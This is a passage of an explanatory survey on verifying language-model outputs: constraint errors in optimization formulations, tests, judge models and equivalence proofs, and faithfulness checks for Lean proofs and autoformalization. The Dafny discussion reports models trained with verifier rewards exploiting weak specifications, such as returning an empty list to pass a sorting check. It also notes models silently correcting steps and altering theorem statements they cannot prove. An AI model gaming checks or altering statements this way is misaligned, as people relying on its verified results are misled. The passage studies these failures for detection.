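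### How often are constraints missing or wrong?

The most careful count comes from *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues had 13 language models formulate the same 484 problems, and experts in operations research, the field that studies such problems, reviewed all 6,292 results. They found constraint errors in 571 of them (9.1%), counting weakened and wrongly written constraints as well as missing ones. The rate ranged from 3.1% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 33.7% for ORLM, a small model trained for optimization problems. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because they expected those models to make too few errors on problems this easy.

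Of the 4,788 formulations that reached the known optimum, 580 (12%) still contained an error of some kind. SIRL, another small specialized model, reached the optimum most often, on 90.3% of problems, but 20.4% of those formulations were wrong. Its developers had trained it with rewards from solver runs. Such training may teach a model to drop slack constraints, as the answer filter in Markov Chain of Thought can. However, comparing SIRL with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of its training.

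Programs that run can still be wrong. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct.

Other studies report constraint errors as a share of all errors, so we can't tell how many problems they affect. Constraint errors that don't involve changes over time made up 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors in *OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on complete optimization projects. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large problems, constraint errors made up 39.1% of the error labels for Claude Opus 4.6. For the newer Claude Fable 5, the largest category was implementation errors, at 32.0%. In *SemOPT* (2026), 40 errors remained after a search method tried to correct the formulations, and 15 of them concerned constraints. The paper attributes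 this to requirements that the problem description implies but doesn't state.

Liu and colleagues report missing constraints at 37.3% on NL4Opt and 20.0% on Mamo ComplexLP, a harder benchmark of 211 problems. They describe these figures only as "the proportion of errors", without naming the language model or giving counts. If the model was GPT-4o-mini, which they used in most of their experiments, 37.3% can't be a share of all NL4Opt problems, because GPT-4o-mini failed only 35.4% of them with a plain prompt.

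The figures are therefore more likely to be shares of the failures. In that case, missing constraints affected about 13% of all NL4Opt problems and 14% of all Mamo ComplexLP problems. The lower percentage on the harder benchmark would then reflect more errors of other kinds rather than fewer missing constraints.

### Rewording the problem

A language model can write different constraints when the same problem is reworded. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) tested this with Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of standard constraint problems. They first gave each problem a new story, such as changing car production to knapsack production, and then added a distracting sentence. The table shows how many of the 11 problems each language model formulated correctly.

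| | Original | New story | New story and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In one problem, each worker in a shop must receive four visits from different secret shoppers. With the original wording, only one of the three models, GPT-4, left out the requirement that the visitors be different. In a version that replaced the workers with law enforcement officers, all three left it out. That version also lacked some redundant calculations that may have helped the models include the requirement in the original.

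In another problem, the task is to design the shortest ruler on which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. When the problem was reworded to be about signal beacons along a path, GPT-4's formulation required only the distances between neighbouring beacons to differ. For four beacons, a solver could then return 0, 1, 3 and 6, where the distance 3 occurs twice. The shortest valid ruler (0, 1, 4, 6) also has length 6, so comparing the optimal lengths would not reveal the error. With five beacons it would, because the optimal length is 10 under GPT-4's formulation and 11 in the original problem.

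The distractions mostly led the models to add requirements or change the goal. The word "maximise" made all three models treat Sudoku as an optimization problem. But some distractions were close to real requirements, such as a wish for each team to be "as interdisciplinary as possible", so a careful human might have included them too. The results for new stories without distractions are better evidence that wording affects the constraints.

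Pellegrino and Mauro counted a formulation as correct if it clearly attempted the intended problem, even if some constraints were wrong. The table therefore probably understates how often the models got a constraint wrong.

### Tests that a correct formulation always passes

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, assign a role to each number in the problem, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or the amount of a resource that one unit uses. Each of their tests changes one or more numbers, solves the formulation again and checks whether the result responds as those roles require.

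| Change | Required response |
|---|---|
| Raise a capacity | The optimum doesn't get worse |
| Set a capacity to 0 where this makes the problem impossible | The solver finds no solution |
| Make one unit of x use an enormous amount of a limited resource | The optimum is the same as with x fixed at 0 |
| Set every requirement to 0 in a problem that only minimizes costs | The optimum is exactly 0 |
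| Swap all the data of two interchangeable products | The optimum doesn't change |

The second test doesn't apply to the example above, because with a limit of 0 the solver can still choose y = 4. It would apply if the problem also required x to be at least 1. A limit of 0 would then leave no solution, but a formulation that omits the limit would still return 12.

Li and Hai prove that a correct formulation passes every test whose preconditions hold, assuming exact arithmetic and correct roles. A failed test therefore proves there is an error and indicates which number is involved. Passing every test does not prove the formulation correct, since a faulty one may still respond correctly to every change tried.

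Some plausible tests would reject correct formulations. For example, a test might set the reward for x to 0 in a maximization problem and expect the same optimum as when x is fixed at 0. Suppose y can't exceed x, x can't exceed 1, and only y earns a reward. The best plan still uses x = 1, because this allows y = 1. Fixing x at 0 would prevent that and lower the optimum, so the test would reject this correct formulation.

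To measure how many errors the tests detect, Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty versions of 326 correct formulations from NL4Opt, each with one error. The table shows the percentage flagged for some types of error. Its first results column shows how often the error left the optimum unchanged, so comparing the optimum with the known answer would have missed it.

| Inserted error | Optimum unchanged | Flagged with a reference | Flagged without a reference | Flagged by threshold rule |
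|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint deleted | 42% | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Inequality reversed | 5% | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Part of the objective deleted | 15% | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 30% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| None (correct formulation) | – | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The threshold rule in the last column comes from ReLoop, an earlier method. The rule multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and, if the optimum changes by less than 5%, flags the formulation, assuming the capacity constraint is missing. It caught most of the deleted constraints but also flagged more than half of the correct formulations.

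For example, suppose the problem is to maximize 3x + 2y, where x + y is at most 4 and y is at most 3. The best choice is x = 4 and y = 0, so the optimum is 12 whatever the limit on y is. Multiplying that limit by 0.001 leaves the optimum unchanged, so the rule flags a correct formulation. A formulation without the limit also returns 12, so changing the limit alone cannot distinguish the two.

Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this problem. At any threshold above zero, the rule flags some correct formulations, and at zero it flags nothing because no change is smaller than zero.

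These false alarms reduce accuracy if a system acts on them. On another benchmark, Mamo EasyLP, Li and Hai took a vote among eight candidate formulations per problem, and accuracy was 43.6%. When they first removed the candidates that the threshold rule flagged, accuracy was 29.8%.

### Errors the tests can't detect

The most serious limitation in practice is that the tests caught 0% of deleted constraints when the tester had no reference formulation. For example, setting a capacity to 0 should leave no solution, but the tester needs a formulation that contains the capacity constraint to know this, and the faulty one no longer does. When a reference was available, the tests caught all 270 deletions for which the required conditions held.

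A simpler rule helps catch some omissions. Li and Hai have the language model list every number in the problem and refer to these numbers in its formulation, and their system rejects a formulation that leaves one out. This would catch the missing limit in the first example, because the formulation would not use the 3.

This check doesn't detect a missing constraint that has no number of its own. In another of Li and Hai's examples, a bakery chain chooses which depots to operate, and a depot can ship only if it is open. They deleted the constraint that enforced this rule for one depot. The optimal cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, but the formulation still passed every test.

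Even with a reference, this method cannot detect an added constraint that has no effect at any of the settings tested. It also cannot detect an objective multiplied by a constant, such as a cost in cents instead of dollars, but this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same.

A test that changes only one number can miss a unit error in that number. Suppose the problem is to maximize 3x + 2y with x + y at most 4, where x and y are quantities of two products that are interchangeable except for their rewards. If the formulation multiplies the reward for x by 10, its optimum is 120 instead of 12. Raising the reward for x still raises the optimum, as it should, so this test doesn't reveal the error. Swapping the two rewards does, because the optimum falls from 120 to 80, while a correct formulation's optimum would stay at 12. The swap test requires two interchangeable products, which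 many problems don't have.

The guarantee against false alarms also fails if the roles are wrong. In a more realistic trial, a language model assigned the roles, and the tests flagged 155 of 562 NL4Opt formulations that had reached the right optimum. A language model reviewed all 155 and people then checked some of them. This review found that 119 were faithful to the text. These false alarms often came from a wrongly assigned role, such as a per-unit rate labelled as a capacity. The other 36 formulations were faulty, but for 31 of them the failed test pointed to the wrong problem. A stricter rule about when to run each test reduced the 155 flags to 13, but the tests then caught fewer faulty formulations.

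Li and Hai compared the tests with judge models on 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations. DeepSeek-V4-flash, taking a majority vote over five attempts, caught 93.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. The tests caught 47.7% of the faulty ones. They couldn't raise false alarms, because Li and Hai had selected the correct formulations from those that had passed the tests.

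In most of its false alarms, the judge flagged a formulation for allowing fractions where the reference also allowed them. Some of these flags may have been reasonable, since the number of trips a fishery makes, for example, must be a whole number.

### Checking the meaning with language models

Liu and colleagues' method, Opt-Verifier, looks for missing constraints without a reference formulation. It uses language models to check both the formulation and its solution.

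The main example has nine reservoirs connected by canals with limited capacities. The task is to send as much water as possible from the first reservoir to the last. GPT-4o-mini wrote a constraint for each canal's capacity but didn't require the water entering an intermediate reservoir to equal the water leaving it. The solver therefore filled every canal, whether or not the water could reach the last reservoir.

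The first check resembles RCoT, which rebuilds a problem from its solution. In one call, the language model describes the original problem's type and its explicit and implicit constraints. In a second, it translates the formulation back into the same kind of description, and in a third, it compares the two descriptions. Because the model classifies the reservoir task as a maximum-flow problem, it can include the balanced-flow constraint that such problems require, even though the text doesn't state it.

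Recalling the standard problem could also cause errors. For example, if the reservoirs could store water, the usual balance constraint would be wrong, and a language model that missed this difference would add a constraint that the problem doesn't have.

In the second check, one model explains the solver's answer in words and another looks for contradictions. In a warehouse problem, this check found that a closed warehouse was supplying 90 units to a customer, which showed that the formulation didn't require a warehouse to be open to supply customers. The check can find a missing constraint only if the solution violates it. The fishery's plan of ten truck trips satisfies the rule about sled dogs, so the check wouldn't detect that the rule was missing.

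Both checks did worse on constraint errors than on errors in the variables or the objective. Liu and colleagues tested them on real errors by language models, with these results for constraints:

| | Errors detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the formulation | 67% | 75% |
| Check of the solution | 79% | 80% |

So between a fifth and a quarter of the flags were wrong. Liu and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct formulations that a check flags. In a second experiment, they reported precision between 83% and 93%, but 90% of the formulations were faulty, so a check that flagged everything would have had a precision of 90%.

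The full method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Mamo ComplexLP from 27.9% to 66.7%. Accuracy was 55.2% without the formulation check and 53.1% without the solution check, so both checks seem to help. Accuracy here means reaching the right optimum, so the gain doesn't show whether the method restored slack constraints.

Li and colleagues' OptArgus also works without a reference. It compares the problem text, the mathematical formulation and the solver code, because a constraint can be lost when the model writes either the formulation or the code. The model may turn "exactly two" into "at most two" in the formulation, or formulate the constraint correctly but omit it from the code.

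The method uses a list of 83 error types: 18 for objectives, 18 for variables, 31 for constraints and 16 for the code. A coordinating model sends each case to one or more of four language models, each with instructions for one group of errors. A fixed procedure then removes duplicate and weakly supported findings.

This division of labour reduced false alarms. OptArgus flagged 14.7% of the 484 correct formulations, compared with 51.7% for a single call to the same language model with the same list of errors. Without the final filtering, the average number of false findings nearly tripled.

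Li and colleagues also inserted single errors into correct formulations to create 1,266 test cases. The method's first finding was correct about the group in 76.7% of cases and about the exact type in 40.3%. The test doesn't cover 13 of the 31 constraint types because there was no clean way to insert the error in any of the 484 problems.

OptArgus detected constraint errors only moderately well on the 6,292 real formulations, with an F1 score of 0.579 compared with 0.504 for the single call. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

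### Proving that two formulations are equivalent

A program can check a formulation much more strictly if there is a trusted one to compare it with. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) does this with Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 works like the SAT solver in Janičić's work on reductions but also handles arithmetic.

Comparing optimal values is not enough to detect a missing constraint, as one example shows. A workshop earns $50 per desk and $30 per bookshelf. It has time to make 100 items and can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks, worth $5,000, with or without the limit on bookshelves. Equivalent formulations can also have different optimal values, for example if one is in cents and the other in dollars.

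SOVER first has a language model match the variables and parameters of the two formulations. Z3 then searches for two kinds of counterexample:

1. A set of values that satisfies all the constraints of one formulation but not of the other. In the workshop, 80 bookshelves and no desks would be one.
2. Two plans that the formulations rank differently, so that the first plan is at least as good as the second according to one objective but not according to the other.

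If neither exists, both formulations allow the same plans and rank them the same way, so their best plans must be the same. For the example with x and y, Z3 could return x = 4 and y = 0, which only the formulation without the limit allows.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on 2,178 pairs of formulations, and it classified 2,173 correctly. In 243 of the pairs, one formulation lacked a constraint that didn't affect the optimum, and SOVER identified 241 of these. It misclassified 3 of the 1,449 equivalent pairs, a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Asking a language model directly whether the formulations were equivalent caught all 243 missing constraints but recognized only 1 of 243 equivalent pairs that differed by a linear change of variables.

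The proof depends on how the language model matches the variables, and a wrong or incomplete match can make equivalent formulations look different. For formulations that can vary in size, the proof covers only the size that Z3 checked.

SOVER is stricter than answer equivalence requires, because both formulations must allow exactly the same plans. Suppose a company has two identical trucks and a model adds the rule that the first must make at least as many trips as the second. SOVER would reject this formulation because the rule excludes some valid plans. But at least one of the best plans always remains, since swapping the trucks makes a plan no better or worse.

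SOVER needs a trusted formulation, so it suits a user who already has a correct one and wants a model to rewrite it to run faster. A user who starts with a word problem usually has nothing to compare the result with. Even a benchmark's reference can be wrong. Li and Hai compared NL4Opt's official formulations with its published answers for 207 test problems and found that they disagreed in 18.

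## What does a proof assistant guarantee about a reduction?

SOVER can prove that two optimization models agree, but only at the size that Z3 checks. A proof assistant can check an argument that covers infinitely many cases. The systems in this section use Lean, a proof assistant and programming language in which people write theorems and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

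Long proofs usually need intermediate claims, or subgoals. An author can state a subgoal in Lean and write the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should go. Lean then treats the subgoal as proved and checks everything else.

### What a sketch with gaps establishes

Suppose the theorem is that the square of every odd whole number n leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, as 9, 25 and 49 do. A proof sketch might have two subgoals, each with `sorry` as its proof:

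1. There is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1.
2. The product k(k + 1) is even.

The rest of the sketch contains no `sorry`. It expands n² = (2k + 1)² to 4k(k + 1) + 1 and uses the second subgoal to show that 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

If this sketch compiles, meaning that Lean accepts the code, and `sorry` appears only in the subgoals, then the two subgoals together imply the theorem, so the split has lost nothing that the final step needs. If the final step also ends in `sorry`, the sketch compiles whatever the subgoals are.

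A sketch can compile even if its subgoals are false. If the second subgoal were that k(k + 1) is divisible by 4, the sketch would still compile, because every multiple of 4 is even. But that subgoal is false at k = 1, where the product is 2, so nobody can complete the proof, even though the theorem is true and the subgoals imply it.

### Taking a subgoal out of its proof

A system that hands a subgoal to a separate prover must restate it as a standalone theorem, including every hypothesis it needs. Restating is also the risky step in factored decomposition, where each subquestion must include its own conditions. The table shows four ways a model might restate the first subgoal.

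| Restated subgoal | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For every odd n, some k has n = 2k + 1 (faithful) | Yes | The proof fits the sketch |
| For every n, some k has n = 2k + 1 ("odd" dropped) | No, false at n = 2 | The prover finds no proof |
| For every odd prime n, some k has n = 2k + 1 ("prime" added) | Yes | The proof doesn't fit the sketch |
| For every odd n, some k has n = 2k or n = 2k + 1 (conclusion weakened) | Yes | The proof doesn't fit the sketch |

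If the model drops "odd", the prover may waste a lot of time, but Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. Dropping a hypothesis is safe here because, as explained earlier, it makes a universal claim stronger. It can even shorten the prover's problem. The second subgoal holds for every whole number k, so a system can leave out n and its oddness.

The last two rows are more dangerous because the prover succeeds. A system that only counted proved subgoals would report that it had proved the theorem. To catch the error, it must replace each `sorry` with a call to the proved subgoal and compile the whole proof again. Lean will then require a proof that n is prime, which the sketch can't supply.

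This last check should also confirm that no `sorry` remains and that the theorem still has its original wording, since a model may alter a statement it can't prove.

### Hilbert: sketch first, then prove

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, combine two kinds of model. The reasoner is a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version, and the prover is a smaller model trained to write Lean. The prover first tries the theorem four times. If it fails, the system splits the theorem:

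1. The reasoner writes an ordinary proof and turns it into a Lean sketch with `sorry` in every subgoal. Lean compiles the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
2. The reasoner restates each subgoal as a separate theorem. The system counts them to make sure that none is missing, and Lean checks that each is well formed.
3. The reasoner rewrites the sketch so that it calls these theorems. Lean compiles it together with their statements, which are still unproved.
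4. The prover tries each subgoal, followed by the reasoner. If both fail, the system splits the subgoal in the same way, down to five levels.

The third step would catch the added word "prime" before the system tried to prove that subgoal. The published algorithm ends by joining the finished proofs to the sketch and returning the result, with no further compilation shown. This is sound as long as each proof is for exactly the statement that Lean compiled in the third step. Compiling the joined proof would remove that condition and take little extra compute.

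Lean can check whether a particular proof of a subgoal works, but a failed proof doesn't show that the subgoal is false. After the prover fails four times, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true and provable. If the reasoner judges that it isn't, the system revises the sketch using the reasoner's explanation of what is wrong. Varambally and colleagues run the prover first because it takes less compute and because a proof shows that the subgoal is true.

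The reasoner often finds faults such as missing hypotheses and unexpected results from Lean's arithmetic. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0, and (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n = 0.

The reasoner can misjudge a subgoal, but this only wastes time and does not make the proof invalid. If it rejects a true subgoal, the system looks for another plan, and if it accepts a false one, later attempts to prove that subgoal fail.

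Hilbert proved 242 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of secondary-school competition problems written in Lean. The prover alone solved about 75% in four attempts. On PutnamBench, which contains 660 problems from an American undergraduate competition, Hilbert proved 462 (70.0%). When the open model gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini as the reasoner, the total fell to 88 (13.3%), about the same share as the prover alone when it could correct its own errors. The procedure therefore seems to need a strong reasoner on hard problems. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better sketches, because the reasoner also writes some of the proofs.

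### MechMath: prove first, then split what failed

A sketch can split off steps that a prover would have handled without help. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write a complete Lean proof and splits it only where it fails. The model gets up to four rounds to fix the errors Lean reports. A program called the Sorrifier then finds the innermost error, replaces that piece of the proof with `sorry` and compiles again. It makes one replacement at a time because a single mistake often causes many error messages further down. Once the proof compiles, only the pieces replaced with `sorry` still need to be proved.

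In the odd-square example, a model might get the algebra right but fail to prove that k(k + 1) is even. Only that claim would become a subgoal.

At each gap, Lean lists all the available hypotheses and what remains to be proved. The reasoner, a model, deliberately drops the hypotheses it judges irrelevant. Varambally and colleagues also let their reasoner prune hypotheses, but theirs works from the text of the sketch, which they found more reliable than extracting subgoals from Lean's internal record.

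MechMath uses Lean to check that each extracted subgoal is well formed, then uses a model to judge whether the subgoal matches the gap and whether it has an obvious counterexample or lacks a hypothesis.

Qiu and colleagues give a real example of a false subgoal from a 2025 Putnam problem. The proof had to show that y(π − y)/π is at most sin y for y between 0 and π/2, which is true. The model tried to go through 2y/π, which is known to be at most sin y in this range. That left a gap for the claim

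y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π.

The surrounding proof compiled, but the claim is false at y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.421 and the right side about 0.318. For positive y, the claim is equivalent to π − y ≤ 2, so it holds only when y ≥ π − 2 ≈ 1.14. The error was in the plan rather than a missing hypothesis, and in such cases the system goes back to repair the larger proof instead of working on the gap.

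MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved none of them in 32 direct attempts. On miniF2F, MechMath and Hilbert each solved 242 of 244 problems. Qiu and colleagues report that MechMath used 512 model calls, while Hilbert needed up to 11,300.

They also compared three ways of handling a failed proof on the first four Putnam problems, with a limit of 128 calls. Starting again solved none of the four, repeatedly repairing the same proof solved three, and replacing the errors with `sorry`, as MechMath does, solved all four. On the fourth problem, repeated repair took 518 minutes and cost $55.70, while MechMath took 114 minutes and cost $19.90. Four problems are too few to show how large the advantage is in general.

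### The step that Lean does not check

If the original problem is in ordinary language rather than Lean, someone first has to translate it. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does it. The translation is also a reduction, but Lean can't check it because it has no access to the original. If the formal statement drops a condition, every later check may still succeed, but the proof will be of a different theorem.

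*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Closed intervals, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, are compact. The three formal versions below all compile. In each, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is continuous on K.

| Formal statement | Provable? | Fault |
|---|---|---|
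| If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes | None |
| Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | No | False if K is empty |
| If K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes | Trivial, since x can equal y |

A failed proof attempt may draw attention to the second version. The third is worse because a prover will quickly prove it. It has the same symbols as the first, but x can now depend on y, so the statement is no longer about a maximum.

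The second version also shows why faithfulness can be hard to define. The English sentence doesn't explicitly require the set to be nonempty, so calling the second version unfaithful depends on what mathematicians usually mean by the sentence.

Training can lead models to exploit such faults. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing programs that passed verification in Dafny, a language that checks programs against formal specifications. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from models that exploited weak specifications without solving the intended task. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the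 input. After Tan removed weak tasks and let models respond to the verifier's feedback, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

Human experts also make these errors. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 pairs of informal problems and formal statements. Experts labelled whether each statement preserves the meaning of its problem, and found errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook theorems.

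If Hilbert's version of miniF2F had the same error rate, about 40 of its 244 problems had unfaithful formal statements, and Hilbert proved nearly all of them. A prover's high score shows that it can prove formal statements, but not that it has solved the same share of the original problems.

Chen and colleagues used the labelled pairs to test how well models judge faithfulness. Precision is the share of accepted statements that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the model accepted.

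| Judge model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.3% |

These figures imply that Gemini accepted roughly a third of the unfaithful statements, while GPT-5 accepted a little under a fifth. Gemini was still the most accurate judge overall because it rarely rejected a faithful statement.

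Judges can still be useful for estimating averages. The researchers' own translation model, ReForm, criticizes and revises its statements as it writes them. Qwen3-235B, acting as the judge, rated 87.7% of the smaller ReForm model's miniF2F statements and 65.6% of its ProofNet statements as faithful, while human reviewers accepted 86.1% and 69.4%. False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in an average, so a judge whose average is accurate can still be wrong about a user's single statement.

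The next table shows how much faithfulness differs from compiling. It covers translations of PutnamBench problems, with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

| Translation model | Compiles | Compiles and is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V1-32B (Workbook version) | 62.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 45.8% |
| ReForm-32B | 83.1% | 62.3% |

Goedel's statements compiled about as often as GPT-5's, but the judge rejected 85% of the Goedel statements that compiled. ReForm did best overall. The judge rejected about a quarter of each model's compiling statements for ReForm and GPT-5, so ReForm's lead over GPT-5 on these problems comes mostly from writing valid Lean more often.

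### Testing what a statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh try to replace the judge's single verdict with many small tests. Their idea is that a statement's meaning shows in what it implies and what implies it. A language model uses the original problem to write probes, statements that should or should not follow from a faithful translation. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and the system spends up to 30 seconds trying to settle each implication. A weighted count of the mismatches gives a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts translations above 0.93, rejects those below 0.78 and sends the rest to a person.

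The system applies a fixed rule, such as deleting a hypothesis, to make a damaged copy of the original problem. It then requests probes that would distinguish the copy from the original, which aims the probes at likely errors.

The researchers test this on DriftBench, which has more than 2,100 pairs of informal and formal statements from six areas of mathematics. Fixed rules introduced the errors in the altered statements, so the type of each error is known. The table shows how many altered statements each method caught while wrongly flagging about 3% of the faithful ones (2% for the first method).

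| Method | Altered statements caught |
|---|---|
| Flag statements that don't compile | 11.4% |
| Flag statements that a prover can't prove | 41.2% |
| Translate back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a judge model | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

The probes detected 93% of missing or altered hypotheses but only 66% of changes in type, such as replacing real numbers with integers. On 384 translations with naturally occurring errors, their agreement with expert labels was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge model's agreement with the labels was 0.58, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

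Mohammad and Sheikh describe the method as certifying faithfulness, which is too strong. They count two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove that each implies the other. But "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true, so any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense, including the real extreme value theorem and its trivial version. The probes can separate these two in practice only because the proof search is limited. A prover may take seconds to derive a consequence of the real theorem from that theorem, but far longer to derive it from the trivial version, because the trivial version doesn't help with the proof. The result therefore depends on how strong the prover is and on whether the models chose, labelled and translated the probes correctly.

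One of the paper's case studies shows how easily a dropped condition can be mistaken for a change of notation. The original theorem is that a structure-preserving map between groups is injective (never sends two elements to the same place) if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. All the probes behaved as expected, and the paper treats the change as a harmless difference in convention that a separate check of the statement's form can flag.

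The monoid version is false. Take pairs of natural numbers under addition, and send (a, b) to a + b. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. The translation dropped the requirement that every element have an inverse, which the theorem needs.

### Breaking a reasoning step on purpose

Some systems check a chain of thought by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. If a step is wrong, a faithful translation of it should be wrong too. If the translator corrects the mistake, the check misses it, because Lean then verifies a step that the model never wrote.

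Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors and had GPT-5.2 change each step slightly to make it invalid. Each tested system translated both versions, and the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the system has made what Cornish and colleagues call a silent correction. If it refutes the translation of a valid step, the system has introduced an error.

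In one example, a valid step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and changing the number 45 to 51 made the step false. Kimina, a model trained for translation, made x a real number in the valid version but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so this added assumption made the premises contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the false step became provable.

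The benchmark adds together three kinds of failure. Suppose a system is asked to translate 100 valid steps and a broken version of each. If the prover refutes 2 of the valid steps and proves 30 of the broken ones, and the system produces no usable Lean for another 5, then at least 37 of the 200 translations (18.5%) are unfaithful. The true number may be higher, because the prover leaves some statements undecided. Cornish and colleagues also count a case as undecided if the prover altered the statement instead of proving it as given.

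The study tested four small models trained for translation and four general ones. All the specialized models made many silent corrections. Of these, Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps, but it made the most silent corrections on the three hardest of the four datasets. The general models made fewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest combined failure rates. The specialized models probably make more silent corrections because developers train them on correct mathematics, which rewards provable output even when the input is wrong.

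Lean has checked a proof for each detected silent correction, so all that remains to be judged is whether the altered step was invalid. Three judge models rated 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

A good score guarantees much less. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1", which would discard nearly all the content.

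### Matching phrase by phrase

An author can't tell what to fix from a single verdict on a statement. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask judges to link each phrase of the informal statement to the Lean code that expresses it and to label each link faithful or unfaithful. If the Lean code omits a required condition, the link for that condition has no code to point to, so the judge has to record the omission.

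Their main example is a theorem about a vector space V from a linear algebra textbook. Earlier in the book, the author explains that the theorems cover both real and complex numbers. ProofNet's formal version covers only complex numbers, so it leaves out the real case. Nobody could find this error from the theorem alone, because the sentence that specifies which numbers it covers is elsewhere in the book.

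Their benchmark, FaithAlign, therefore supplies the surrounding definitions and any unstated assumptions. It has 460 statements with 4,982 links, which four graduate-level experts annotated over about eight person-months. Of the statements, 296 contain at least one defect.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, was the best of eight models at locating defects. It judged whether a whole statement was faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful groups, but its F1 score for individual defects was 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

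The F1 score also depends on whether the model divides a statement into the same phrases as the experts, so a low score does not always mean that the model missed the problem. In statements with exactly two defects, Astra found just one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each defect independently at the same rate. Finding one defect may lead the model to stop looking, so an author who fixes what the model reports should have the statement checked again.

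FaithAlign does not certify new translations. Its labels are human judgments, and the links a model produces for a new statement are model judgments. These links give a person specific claims to check, but the person must still look for phrases the model never linked.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether models can identify when they lack the information to judge a statement. They removed the informal context and assumptions from 146 statements, which left 85 that could be faithful or unfaithful depending on the missing material. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. It usually assumed a reading and gave a definite verdict. When the researchers supplied one context that made the statement faithful and another that made it unfaithful, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases.
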